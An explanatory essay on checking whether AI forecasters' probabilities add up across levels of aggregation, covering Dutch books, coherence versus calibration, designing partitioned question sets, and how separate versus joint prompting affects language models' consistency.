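# Checking whether an AI forecaster's predictions add up across levels of aggregation

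## What it means for forecasts to add up

An AI forecaster is a system, now usually a large language model, that answers questions about the future with probabilities. One way to test it before the outcomes are known is to ask for the probability of a broad event, ask separately for the probabilities of the narrower events that make it up, and compare the answers. Suppose a country is about to get a new prime minister, and someone asks an AI four questions, each in a fresh session so that it cannot see its earlier answers. The AI gives a 20% probability that the next prime minister will come from the first of three regional parties, 15% for the second, and 10% for the third. When asked whether the next prime minister will come from any of the three parties, it answers 35%.

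The three narrow answers sum to 45%. A prime minister belongs to one party at a time, so no two of the narrow events can occur together, and the three cover every way the broad event can happen. Such a division is called a partition, and the probabilities of its parts must sum to the probability of the whole. The gap is the sum of the forecasts for the parts minus the direct forecast for the whole, and here its size is ten percentage points.

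The AI's answers cannot all be right, though each is defensible on its own. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If the AI will buy or sell at its own prices, a bettor can buy the ticket on the whole for $0.35 and sell the AI the three tickets on the parts for $0.20, $0.15 and $0.10, or $0.45 in all. The bettor is then $0.10 ahead before the vote and keeps that money whatever the result. If one of the three parties supplies the prime minister, the bettor collects $1 on the whole and pays out $1 on the winning part. If some other party does, no ticket pays.

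A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the forecaster's own probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to construct one when the probabilities of two parts don't add up to the probability of the whole. It notes that each bet is fair at the forecaster's own probabilities, with an expected profit of zero, even though the bets together guarantee a loss. If the parts cost more than the whole, the bettor sells the parts and buys the whole, and if the whole costs more, the bettor does the reverse. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a language model that gave the whole a higher probability than its parts combined. It put 0.4000 on a stock's return landing between zero and one standard deviation below it, 0.3833 on the return landing between zero and one standard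 deviation above, and 0.8167 on the two ranges together. On tickets that pay a dollar, a bettor could buy the parts for 78.33 cents and sell the whole for 81.67 cents, making a little over three cents.

Philosophers have objected to treating this as a matter of money. The forecaster can decline to bet, and there may be no bookmaker to bet with. Someone who took the other side of all four trades in the election would even give the AI a sure ten cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has called a Czech book. These objections concern whether exposure to a sure loss makes a believer irrational, which is still in dispute. They don't affect the arithmetic. However one spreads probability over the possible election results, three separate shares cannot add up to 45% if their total is 35%. Nobody can trade against the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, and they use the bettor's profit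 only to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are.

### De Finetti's theorem

A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who gave the word this use in 1937, connected it to betting. By the theorem that carries his name, a set of forecasts admits no Dutch book if, and only if, it is coherent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits one half, that coherent forecasts are safe from a Dutch book, to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.)

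Suppose the AI had answered 20%, 15% and 10% for the parts and 45% for the whole. A single probability distribution produces all four numbers if it gives the parts those three probabilities and everyone else the remaining 55%. Under that distribution, every ticket pays on average exactly what it costs, so any bundle of tickets has an average profit of zero and cannot make money in every outcome.

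The other half takes some geometry. Write the four answers as a point (a, b, c, w), with w for the whole. The coherent points are those where w = a + b + c, no number is negative and w is at most 1. They form a flat region, and the AI's point (0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.35) lies off it. The coefficients in the equation w − a − b − c = 0 give the winning bet, in which the bettor buys one ticket on the whole and sells one on each part. The same method works for any finite list of questions. The coherent points form a solid with flat faces, a flat surface can always separate an outside point from it, and the coefficients in that surface's equation are the winning stakes. With many overlapping questions, a computer finds the stakes by linear programming, which also gives one possible measure of how incoherent the forecasts are.

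The theorem holds in both directions, which matters for testing. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model's answers pass, no further test of those same answers can reject them as probabilities. But this guarantee covers only the questions that were asked. If the tester had asked only about the three parties, the answers of 20%, 15% and 10% would have passed, and so would 35% on its own. Adding questions can expose incoherence but never remove it. Coherence is therefore a property of a set of answers together with the logical relations among the questions, so none of the AI's four numbers can be singled out as the incoherent one. The bet wins against all four jointly and doesn't show whether 35% is too low or one of the parties' numbers is too high.

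### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Nothing so far has compared a forecast with an event. Two other properties do, and people often run them together with coherence.

Forecasts are calibrated when events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 2/3 chance of rain. Nobody can validate that single judgment, but over many days with the same forecast, it should rain on about two in three. If it rains on only half of them, the forecasts are miscalibrated, but anyone who knows this can still use them by reading this meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2.

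Accuracy is closeness to what actually happens, and it is usually measured by the Brier score. Each outcome is coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability, averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.65² = 0.4225 if the event happens and 0.35² = 0.1225 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treated 0.25 as the level of random guessing and excluded from their analysis the forecasters that did worse.

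Squaring the error gives a forecaster reason to state the probability it actually holds. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it holds. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

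A forecaster can be coherent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%: absurd, and perfectly coherent whatever events one asks about. In the election, the equivalent is a forecaster who gives 100% to the first party, nothing to the other two, and 100% to the three together. The numbers add up. If a fourth party then takes office, this forecaster's four answers have an average Brier score of 0.50, while the AI with its ten-point gap scores about 0.05. (If the first party wins, the dogmatist scores a perfect zero and the AI about 0.27. One election says little about a forecaster's accuracy, which is part of the trouble with measuring it.)

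A forecaster can be calibrated on every question and still be incoherent across them. Suppose there are 200 elections like this one. In 100 of them, the polls are good for the three regional parties, which go on to supply 20, 15 and 10 of the prime ministers. In the other 100, the polls are poor and the parties supply 10, 10 and 5. When asked about a single party, the AI uses the polls and answers 20%, 15% and 10% in the good years and 10%, 10% and 5% in the poor ones. When asked about the three parties together, it ignores the polls and always answers 35%, because the parties supplied 70 of the 200 prime ministers overall. All of these answers are calibrated, but in each good year the single-party forecasts sum to 45% while the combined forecast is 35%, as in the opening example. In each poor year, the single-party forecasts sum to only 25%.

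The AI's forecasts don't add up because it used the polls for some questions but not for another. In *Hierarchical forecasting*, Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) prove that for quantities that sum, such as regional and national sales, the best possible forecasts from the same information must add up, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Forecasts based on different information may not add up, even when each is the best its own information allows. The proof also covers probabilities, since the probability of an event is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. An AI whose forecasts don't add up can therefore still have a respectable record on each question, but its answers can't all be the best possible forecasts from the same information. In the good years of the example, the AI could have improved its 35% forecast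 by using its own answers about the parties.

### A test that needs no outcomes

Evaluators value the check because they can run it before the outcome is known. In the opening example, finding the gap took only four answers and one addition. Accuracy and calibration can't be measured until the events happen, and the forecasts people most want from an AI are often about events far off. The standard substitute is backtesting, in which the evaluator asks about past events with known outcomes, but a language model may have seen those outcomes in its training data. Paleka and colleagues add that some new kinds of question have no useful past to test on, as was the case for pandemics before 2020. They published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, which an evaluator can use to score a model today.

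Andrews and Sarkar tested longer-range forecasts by asking for the probability of various one-day stock returns on the first trading day after a date two, five and ten years ahead. They found that betting against the answers would guarantee a profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked at each distance. The method would be the same for forecasts fifty years ahead. It also takes little work, since a program can write thousands of related questions and the way it builds them determines how the answers should relate. Andrews warns, however, that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational belief and choice and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

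The check has two origins, one of them in economics. In 1942 Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade worked on estimates for Britain's national accounts, whose components have to balance but don't as first measured. *Hierarchical learning, forecasting coherent spatio-temporal individual and aggregated building loads* (Leprince, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of enforcing such balances to that year and the name "reconciliation" to 1988. Forecasters of sales, tourism and electricity demand adopted the idea because they tend to build a separate model for each region and another for the total, and the regional forecasts then don't add up to the forecast total. In that field, *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) defines forecasts as coherent if they satisfy the known constraints. This definition is slightly too weak for probabilities,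 since parts of 60%, 50% and 40% add up correctly to a whole of 150%, but no probability can exceed 100%.

The second source of this work is the study of human judgment. In the 1978 paper by Lindley and two colleagues, one of the three estimated the probabilities of what another would eventually die of: heart failure 0.33, cancer 0.27, any other disease 0.23, and something other than natural causes 0.12. These add up to 0.95 instead of 1. Lindley and colleagues remark that such failures are common once there are more than two or three possibilities, and they compare the assessor to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not quite fit plane geometry. The surveyor adjusts the readings until they fit, and ends up with better estimates. The adjustment of national accounts rests on the same idea, though the two lines of work developed separately. Lindley and colleagues admitted that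 the comparison is imperfect, because a surveyor can measure the same angle again, whereas a person asked the same question twice remembers the first answer. A language model can be asked again in a fresh session, where it has no access to its first answer.

One version of Lindley and colleagues' method assumes that a person has a set of coherent probabilities in mind but reports them with error, much as a surveyor takes imperfect measurements of a real hill. It is an open question whether a language model has such probabilities, and Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any beliefs behind them. That leaves two questions about the AI that said 45% by one route and 35% by the other. The first is about competence, and asks whether the gap marks it as a poor forecaster and whether a gap of zero would have marked it as a good one.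 The second is about honesty, meaning whether the AI states what it believes. If it has a single belief about the three parties, at least one of its answers failed to report it, through either a mistake or a misreport. The gap could also mean that it had no single belief to report.

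## Choosing forecasts that must add up

The ten-point gap in the election example was the AI's error because a prime minister comes from only one party. The same four numbers can be sound when the events can happen together. Suppose an AI gives a 20% chance of drought next summer in one region, 15% in a second and 10% in a third, and a 35% chance of drought in at least one of them. Two regions can have a drought in the same summer, and adding the regional probabilities counts such summers twice.

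The chance of a drought in at least one region depends on how often the droughts coincide. If the second and third regions have droughts only in summers when the first does too, that chance is 20%. If no two regions ever have a drought together, it is 45%. If the regions are independent, the probability that none has a drought is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612, so the chance of at least one is 38.8%. Any answer from 20% to 45% is coherent, and 35% suits neighbouring regions, where one dry summer tends to affect several. If a tester reported the ten-point gap between 35% and 45% as an error, the fault would be in the question set.

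One remedy is to test only whether the probability of the whole falls within its limits. One of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues requires the probability of "P or Q" to be at least the larger of the two separate probabilities and at most their sum. This is safe but lenient, since in the drought example it accepts any answer within a 25-point range. For a sharper test, the tester can rewrite the parts so that they no longer overlap, asking about drought in the first region, drought in the second but not the first, and drought in the third but in neither of the others. These probabilities must sum exactly to the probability of at least one drought. Or the tester can keep the original parts and change the whole, by asking for the expected number of regions in drought. The answer must be 0.45 however much the droughts coincide, because a summer with two droughts now counts as two.

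### Kinds of hierarchy

The aggregation level of a forecast is how broad or fine it is. For example, a forecast can cover a whole country, a region, or a district within a region. A tester can divide a broad forecast into finer ones in several ways, and each way needs its own precautions to keep the finer forecasts from overlapping.

The simplest way to divide a question is by outcome, as in the election. This works for any contest whose rules allow only one winner, but not for a prize that two people can share, because the outcomes can then overlap.

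Businesses usually divide by place or group, so that sales by store add up to sales by distribution centre and then to sales for the company. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* sets out a many-to-one rule for such structures: many lower units feed into one higher unit, and no lower unit feeds into two. In its example of a violation, a customer that makes cars in Germany and the UK is listed under both "automotive" and "Europe" and so is counted twice in the total. The chapter's solution is to keep separate hierarchies for industry and geography. A dual national would cause the same problem in a set of questions about the nationality of the next UN secretary-general. Separate hierarchies also give the tester another check, because two partitions of the same event must have equal sums, even if nobody asks about the event itself.

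When a question about whether an event will happen is divided by time, the tester should ask for the probability that the first such event falls in each period. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake is 10% in each quarter of the year, independently of the other quarters. These four chances sum to 40%, but the chance of at least one large earthquake in the year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%, because some years have large earthquakes in more than one quarter. The probabilities that the year's first large earthquake falls in each quarter are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%, which sum to 34.4%. The periods also must not overlap, as January to March and February to April do.

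Divisions by group and by time can be combined. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the equations for a total with two components, each measured by quarter, by half-year and by year. There are 21 numbers, linked by 13 equations. Only the eight quarterly values of the two components are free to vary, and the other 13 numbers follow from them. The paper uses GDP and tourist numbers, but the same equations apply to an AI's expected counts of anything.

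Numerical thresholds produce nested events, whose probabilities don't add. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use the example of a candidate who may win by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. Every win by 5% is also a win by 1%, so the second probability can't exceed the first, but the difference between them isn't fixed. To get a sum, the tester also asks for the probability of winning by at least 1% but less than 5%. That probability plus the probability of winning by at least 5% must equal the probability of winning by at least 1%. Andrews and Sarkar build all their questions from ranges like these. They divide a stock's return into four bins, which can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. For two stocks, they also include the 16 pairings of a bin from one with a bin from the other.

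The last kind of hierarchy divides an event by an unobserved cause. The law of total probability requires P(X) to equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over the cases z of a partition. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests this on invented records. In one, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and the Vigoum Gazette reports that it will stay open. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, but the records don't show which kind the Gazette is. Given all the evidence, the Gazette is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted sum is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct forecast for the plant closing. Potash asked five questions in separate sessions: one about the plant, one about each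 kind of source, and one about the plant given each kind. With K possible causes, the test takes 1 + 2K questions.

### Averages add, medians do not

The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and so do expected values, whether or not the quantities are independent. Most other single-number summaries of a forecast do not add up this way.

For example, two independent waiting times might each follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, the standard model for an event that is equally likely at any moment. The expected total wait is two years, the sum of the two means. The median of each wait is 0.69 years, and the two medians sum to 1.39. The median of the total is 1.68 years, because the chance that the total wait exceeds t years is (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ, which falls to one half at t = 1.68. A forecaster who gave all three medians correctly would therefore show a gap of 0.29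 years between the median of the total and the sum of the medians.

Other quantiles don't add up either, and the error isn't always in the same direction. Each wait has a 90% chance of ending within 2.30 years, and twice that is 4.61, but the total wait has a 90% chance of ending within 3.89. As *Forecasting hierarchies* explains, high demand at one store tends to offset low demand at another, so the 90% quantile for a whole network is usually much lower than the sum of the stores' 90% quantiles, and a central depot needs less safety stock than the stores would need separately. Most likely values also don't add up, since the most likely length is zero for each wait above but one year for their total.

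If a tester asks an AI "How many cases do you expect in each region?", the AI may reasonably answer with a median or a most likely value, because "expect" is ambiguous in ordinary English. The tester should ask for the mean by name and define it as the average over all possible outcomes.

### False alarms

Even with the right kind of hierarchy, a question set can contain faults that show up as gaps. The most common is probably a missing "other" category. The probabilities that each party will supply the next prime minister should sum to 100% only if the list also covers independents, new parties and the possibility that nobody takes office before the deadline. Andrews and Sarkar faced this problem in their long-range stock forecasts, because a company may no longer be listed in ten years. A forecaster who put the chance of delisting at 30% would rightly spread only 70% over the four bins.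 Andrews and Sarkar therefore told the model to make every probability conditional on the stock still being listed, and to set none aside for delisting. A tester can find a missing category by looking for an outcome that makes the whole true and every part false, and an overlap by looking for one that makes two parts true at once.

Differences in criteria and dates between levels are harder to spot because they are in the small print. One of Paleka and colleagues' sample questions is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030. If an AI goes by the title for one question and by the criteria for a related one, the gap between its answers is its probability that the first landing happens during 2030. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by telling the forecaster to follow the resolution criteria wherever they conflict with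 the question text. The tester still has to make sure that the dates, sources and definitions in those criteria match across the set.

A conditional question can also sound like a causal one, as in "If the central bank raises interest rates in March, will inflation exceed 4% in June?" A rate rise is evidence that inflation is already high, which raises the probability. A forecaster who instead imagines imposing the rise from outside would lower the probability, because higher rates restrain inflation. The law of total probability requires the answer that treats the rise as evidence.

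One of Potash's items shows how large the difference can be. Technicians charged 341 of 500 batteries slowly, and 204 of those, or 59.8%, kept more than 80% of their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted better anyway. Had they charged all 500 slowly, the rate would have been 52.6%. A tester who multiplied this causal figure by the share of batteries that were slow-charged, 68.2%, would conclude that 35.9% of all batteries were both slow-charged and long-lasting. The true share is 40.8%. Language models also make the opposite error. On another battery item, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each answered a question about imposing a charging method with the rate among batteries that had happened to receive it. The question stated explicitly that the method was imposed, so the models were at fault, not the wording. For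 ordinary conditional questions, Potash used the phrase "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following", which makes clear that the condition is something learned and not an intervention.

Rounding alone can make coherent forecasts appear not to add up. With three parts and a whole, all rounded to whole percentages, each answer can be off by half a point and the gap by two points. If the AI rounds to the nearest 5%, the gap can be off by ten points. The election forecasts could therefore have come from a coherent forecaster whose unrounded numbers were 17.5%, 12.5% and 7.5% for the parts and 37.5% for the whole, with the parts rounded up and the whole rounded down. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so that rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of a bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

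Rounding can also make the probabilities of nested events equal. Freedman and Toni (*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, 2025) counted it as an error when a model gave a claim and a more specific version of it the same probability. They argued that the specific version must be less likely because it always leaves out something possible. That is right for exact probabilities, but a forecaster who holds 62% and 60% and rounds to the nearest five answers 60% to both. Yuan and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues accept equal probabilities, which is safer when answers are coarse.

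### Questions written by language models

A program can build questions about stock returns from numerical bins, but questions about politics or science need a writer who understands the subject, and researchers now mostly use language models to write them. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write claims and then a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each, and they checked every variant by hand. This was feasible with 517 original claims, but larger sets need automatic checking.

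Yuan and colleagues started from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes/no questions from prediction markets and statistical datasets, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a cluster of related questions around each one. The clusters follow three kinds of constraint. The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to 1. The probabilities of a partition's members, always three or more here, must also sum to 1. In a chain of nested events, each event implies the next, so the probabilities must never fall along the chain. Another language model then judged whether each cluster had the intended logic.

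The judge rejected partitions most often, turning down 35 of 404 candidates, compared with 25 of 1,587 nested chains and one of 1,581 complements. To check the judge, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 approved groups from each family by hand and found no errors. This is reassuring, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out errors. If 5.82% of the approved groups were faulty, a random sample of that size would still contain no faulty ones one time in twenty, so the error rate is at most 5.82% with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 21 of the 369 approved partitions would be faulty.

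In their verification instructions for GPT-4o, Paleka and colleagues give examples of such errors. One pairs "at least 50 percent of the world's population lives in Asia by 2050" with "Asia has at least 3 billion residents by 2050". The second follows from the first only if the world population is at least 6 billion, which neither question mentions. Another example replaces a numerical definition of an epidemic with "a large number of people", which makes the question vaguer but not broader. Their instructions for writing "or" questions tell the model to use "Will either of the following occur?" because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" can sound like a request to choose between them.

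It may help to use a judge from a different company. For part of his test set, Potash had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash break factual claims into independent sub-claims and then audit its own work in a second pass. Gemini accepted 908 items, and Anthropic's Claude re-checked those and passed 849. Some of the 59 that Claude rejected may have been sound, but dropping a sound item does little harm to a test set.

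A faulty item can make the test result wrong. Suppose a generated partition omits a case to which the AI gives 15%. A coherent AI's answers then sum to 85%, and the tester records a shortfall of 15 points. If two parts both include such a case, the sum is 115%. A fault can also hide an AI's error, since answers that would sum to 115% on the complete partition sum to exactly 100% if the 15% case is missing. Adjusting the forecasts to satisfy the false constraint then makes good forecasts worse.

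### Tests that are too easy to pass

A valid question set can still be useless if almost any forecaster would pass it. Freedman and Toni give the example of taking a claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and narrowing it by adding that they are also more than twice as tall. Any model will give the narrower claim a probability near zero, so the comparison is valid but uninformative. They therefore kept their variants close to the original in probability. Potash kept only items whose correct answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because near 0 or 1 the two sides of the equation agree almost automatically. The correct conditional probabilities also had to differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15. If they were nearly equal, any weights would give nearly the same total, and a mistake about the hidden cause would not show. Paleka and colleagues had a model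 score 2,000 possible pairs of questions for relevance to each other and kept the top 200 for each check. Without this filter, an AI might have to estimate the probability of two unrelated events both happening, such as a politician winning an election and someone breaking the deadlift record.

The easiest way to pass a weak test is to answer 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this passes three of their checks. The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%, two wordings of the same question get the same answer, and the law of total probability holds because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Answering 50% also passes any test of nested events that accepts ties. But the answers sum to 150% on a three-way partition and 500% on a ten-way partition, when they should sum to 100%.

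Many forecasters lean towards 50%, and a yes/no pair cannot detect that. Suppose a forecaster starts with coherent probabilities and moves each one a fraction λ of the way to 50%, so that it states (1 − λ)p + λ/2 instead of p. Over a partition of n parts, the stated probabilities sum to 1 + λ(n/2 − 1). With two parts, the sum is 100% however strong the lean. With λ = 0.2, three parts sum to 110% and six parts to 140%. A yes/no pair tests whether the AI recognises a negation and subtracts from 100%. To pass with three or more parts, the AI must consider how many alternatives there are and how they compare.

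Yuan and colleagues' results fit this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 web search and asked it each question in their clusters separately. For complementary pairs, the sums of its answers missed 100% with a mean squared error of 0.047, a typical miss of about 22 percentage points. For partitions, the mean squared error was 0.224, or about 47 points. Faulty questions can't explain much of the partition error. Even if 5.82% of the partitions were wrong and each fault moved the sum by 50 points, they would contribute only about 0.015. If the errors were random and independent, the mean squared error would grow in proportion to the number of answers, so it would be one and a half times as large for three answers as for two. The observed ratio is nearly five, although partitions with more than three parts account for some of the difference, and the partitions cover only about a quarter of the original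 questions.

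## Asking the AI for the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 each question separately, and its probabilities for the parts of a partition typically added up to a total 47 points away from 100%. If one prompt had contained all the parts, the model could have made them sum to 100% by arithmetic alone. The same questions can therefore give a large gap or none, depending on how the tester asks them, and each way of asking tests something different. The stock-return experiment by Andrews and Sarkar is the most thorough study of these choices.

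### Fourteen questions about the next day

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each one, they showed a model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The bins form 14 events, and the model answered a question about each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar chose this format to mimic ordinary use, in which different people ask questions without sharing context. The experiment, including all its variants, collected 365,100 answers.

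They scored each set of answers by the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, counting a ticket's $1 payout as its stake. If the answers are adjusted to be coherent while keeping the largest change as small as possible, that largest change equals the score. The election forecasts would score 0.025, because they add up if each of the four answers moves by 2.5 percentage points. Answering 50% to all 14 stock questions would score 0.25.

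The mean profit varied by a factor of nearly 100 across the 15 models, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's result is close to the score for answering 50% to every question. Newer and stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. Even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent, and a bettor could have guaranteed a profit of at least a tenth of a cent per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least one cent on six.

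Brier scores, by contrast, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns follow a normal curve, even a forecaster who states exactly the right probabilities scores about 0.205 on these questions, and that floor is the same for every model. The remaining differences are larger than they look. If the best model's probabilities were exactly right, the worst model's would be off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question.

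The two rankings largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Coherence distinguished more pairs of models than the Brier score did. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed in profit by more than sampling error would explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score. Some of the newer models may have seen these returns in training, which could improve both scores.

Questions that link two stocks raised the incoherence further. On each date, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B both stocks' histories and asked 44 questions, with 14 about each stock and 16 about pairs of bins, such as the first stock landing in its lowest bin and the second in its highest. The 16 joint questions added 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit, which is more than the model's average guaranteed profit on single stocks. Showing both histories raised the profit even on questions about one stock.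 Questions that link returns on different days, up to four days ahead, also raised it.

Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so some of this rise could come from the number of questions alone. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets that each had eight questions. In a "linked" set on two stocks, four joint questions cover every way the first stock can land in one bin, so their probabilities must sum to the probability of that bin. In a "dispersed" set, the joint questions belong to different bins and no such sum applies. The linked sets gave 0.0010 more guaranteed profit than the dispersed sets for two stocks, and similar sets gave 0.0021 more for two days. A tester will find more incoherence by asking for one complete breakdown than by asking for scattered combinations.

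### Separate sessions or one prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked for the forecasts, one feature at a time, again with GPT-OSS-120B. Listing all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it. Asking together about two events that were neither nested nor complementary increased it, so putting two questions in one prompt doesn't help by itself.

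Every prompt described all four bins, so missing information about the alternatives can't explain the gaps in the separate sessions. In each session, the model could have estimated the probabilities of all four bins and based its answer on them. If those estimates had been the same in every session, its answers would have been coherent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast on questions about politics, markets and war. They built 30 scenarios, mostly from ForecastBench questions: ten complementary pairs, ten chains of six thresholds, and ten pairs that put one question in two wordings. They tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B. In separate chats, more than half the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and type. In a single chat, where each model could see its earlier answers,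 the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Gemini gave these answers in separate chats:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Coherence requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone other than a Democrat win it? | 55% | a sum of 100% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China do neither? | 88% | a sum of 100% |
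| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | a second answer no higher than the first |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | equal answers |

The violation rates count small and large errors equally, so the five-point excess on the US election counts as much as the 23-point excess on Taiwan. A chain of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order makes the whole chain count as a violation. One of the reworded pairs is faulty. One question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These flaws affect the rates more than the difference between the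 two settings, since both settings used the same questions.

The low rates in a single chat are weaker evidence of good forecasting than they seem. An AI that can see its own answer of 35% for a blockade can subtract to get 65% for no blockade, and the two add up whether or not 35% was sensible. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a drawback to joint questioning in a different task. They gave language models a few points on an unknown curve, along with the type of curve, and asked for its height at other positions, either one at a time or all in one answer. The joint answers were more consistent with each other but matched the given points and curve type less well, because each new value built on the ones before it. The models answered without reasoning first, so the drawback may be smaller for models that do reason.

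Joint questioning therefore shows whether a model can make its forecasts add up when it gives them together, while separate questioning shows whether they add up even when it gives them one at a time. The separate test is closer to what happens when several departments question the same AI independently, and the joint test is more useful to a planner who always asks for a full regional breakdown.

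Both separate sessions and a joint prompt are worth running. A gap that disappears in the joint prompt means that the model can do the arithmetic but doesn't apply it across sessions, while a gap that remains points to a failure of arithmetic or understanding. The joint prompt also shows which forecasts change. If the election AI answers 20%, 15%, 10% and 45% when it sees all four questions, it has changed only its forecast for the whole.

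### Wording and background information

If the wording changes between levels, the tester can't tell whether the forecasts fail to add up because of the change in level or the change in wording. In the India–Pakistan example, a change of phrase moved Gemini's answer from 3% to 10% and Gemma's from 20% to 10%. It is safest to use one template for every level and change only the event. Andrews and Sarkar found that next-day forecasts were more coherent when the preamble mentioned the next three days rather than the next two.

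Conditional questions need careful wording. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how far a new fact shifts a model's probability in everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained, given that the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas. The prompt introduced the fact with either "you learned" or "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, "you learned" shifted the probability further, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A tester who uses the law of total probability should therefore introduce every case in the same words and as established fact, as Potash's phrase about "a completely reliable check" does.

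The background information should also be the same in every session, but giving the AI more of it doesn't always help. In the stock experiment, adding a count of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin made the forecasts more coherent. Naming the company made them somewhat less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent, as did telling the model to count the returns in each bin and then adjust the proportions by judgment.

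Miscounting may explain why supplying the counts helped and the procedure hurt. In the case where a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges but 0.8167 to both together, the answers match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted past days, finding 47 in the two ranges when asked about each separately but 49 when asked about both together. Supplying the counts removes that source of error, while the procedure makes the model count and then adjust again in every session.

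Andrews and Sarkar also tried adding a short note from the person asking to all 14 prompts. Most of the seven notes they tried raised the incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Of the two with the largest effects, one expressed optimism about the stock and the other a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The worst note raised incoherence about tenfold. Repeating the same note in every prompt can do this by shifting all the answers in the same direction. If each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 70%, four bins that summed to 100% now sum to 118%. Real users add different remarks to different questions, which could widen the gaps between the answers further. Testers can leave such remarks out to isolate the model's arithmetic, or include some to see how the AI behaves in use.

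Asking each question repeatedly helped little. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each question before scoring them, but 95% of the answers were identical all five times, so averaging changed little and could not correct any miscount that recurred in every session.

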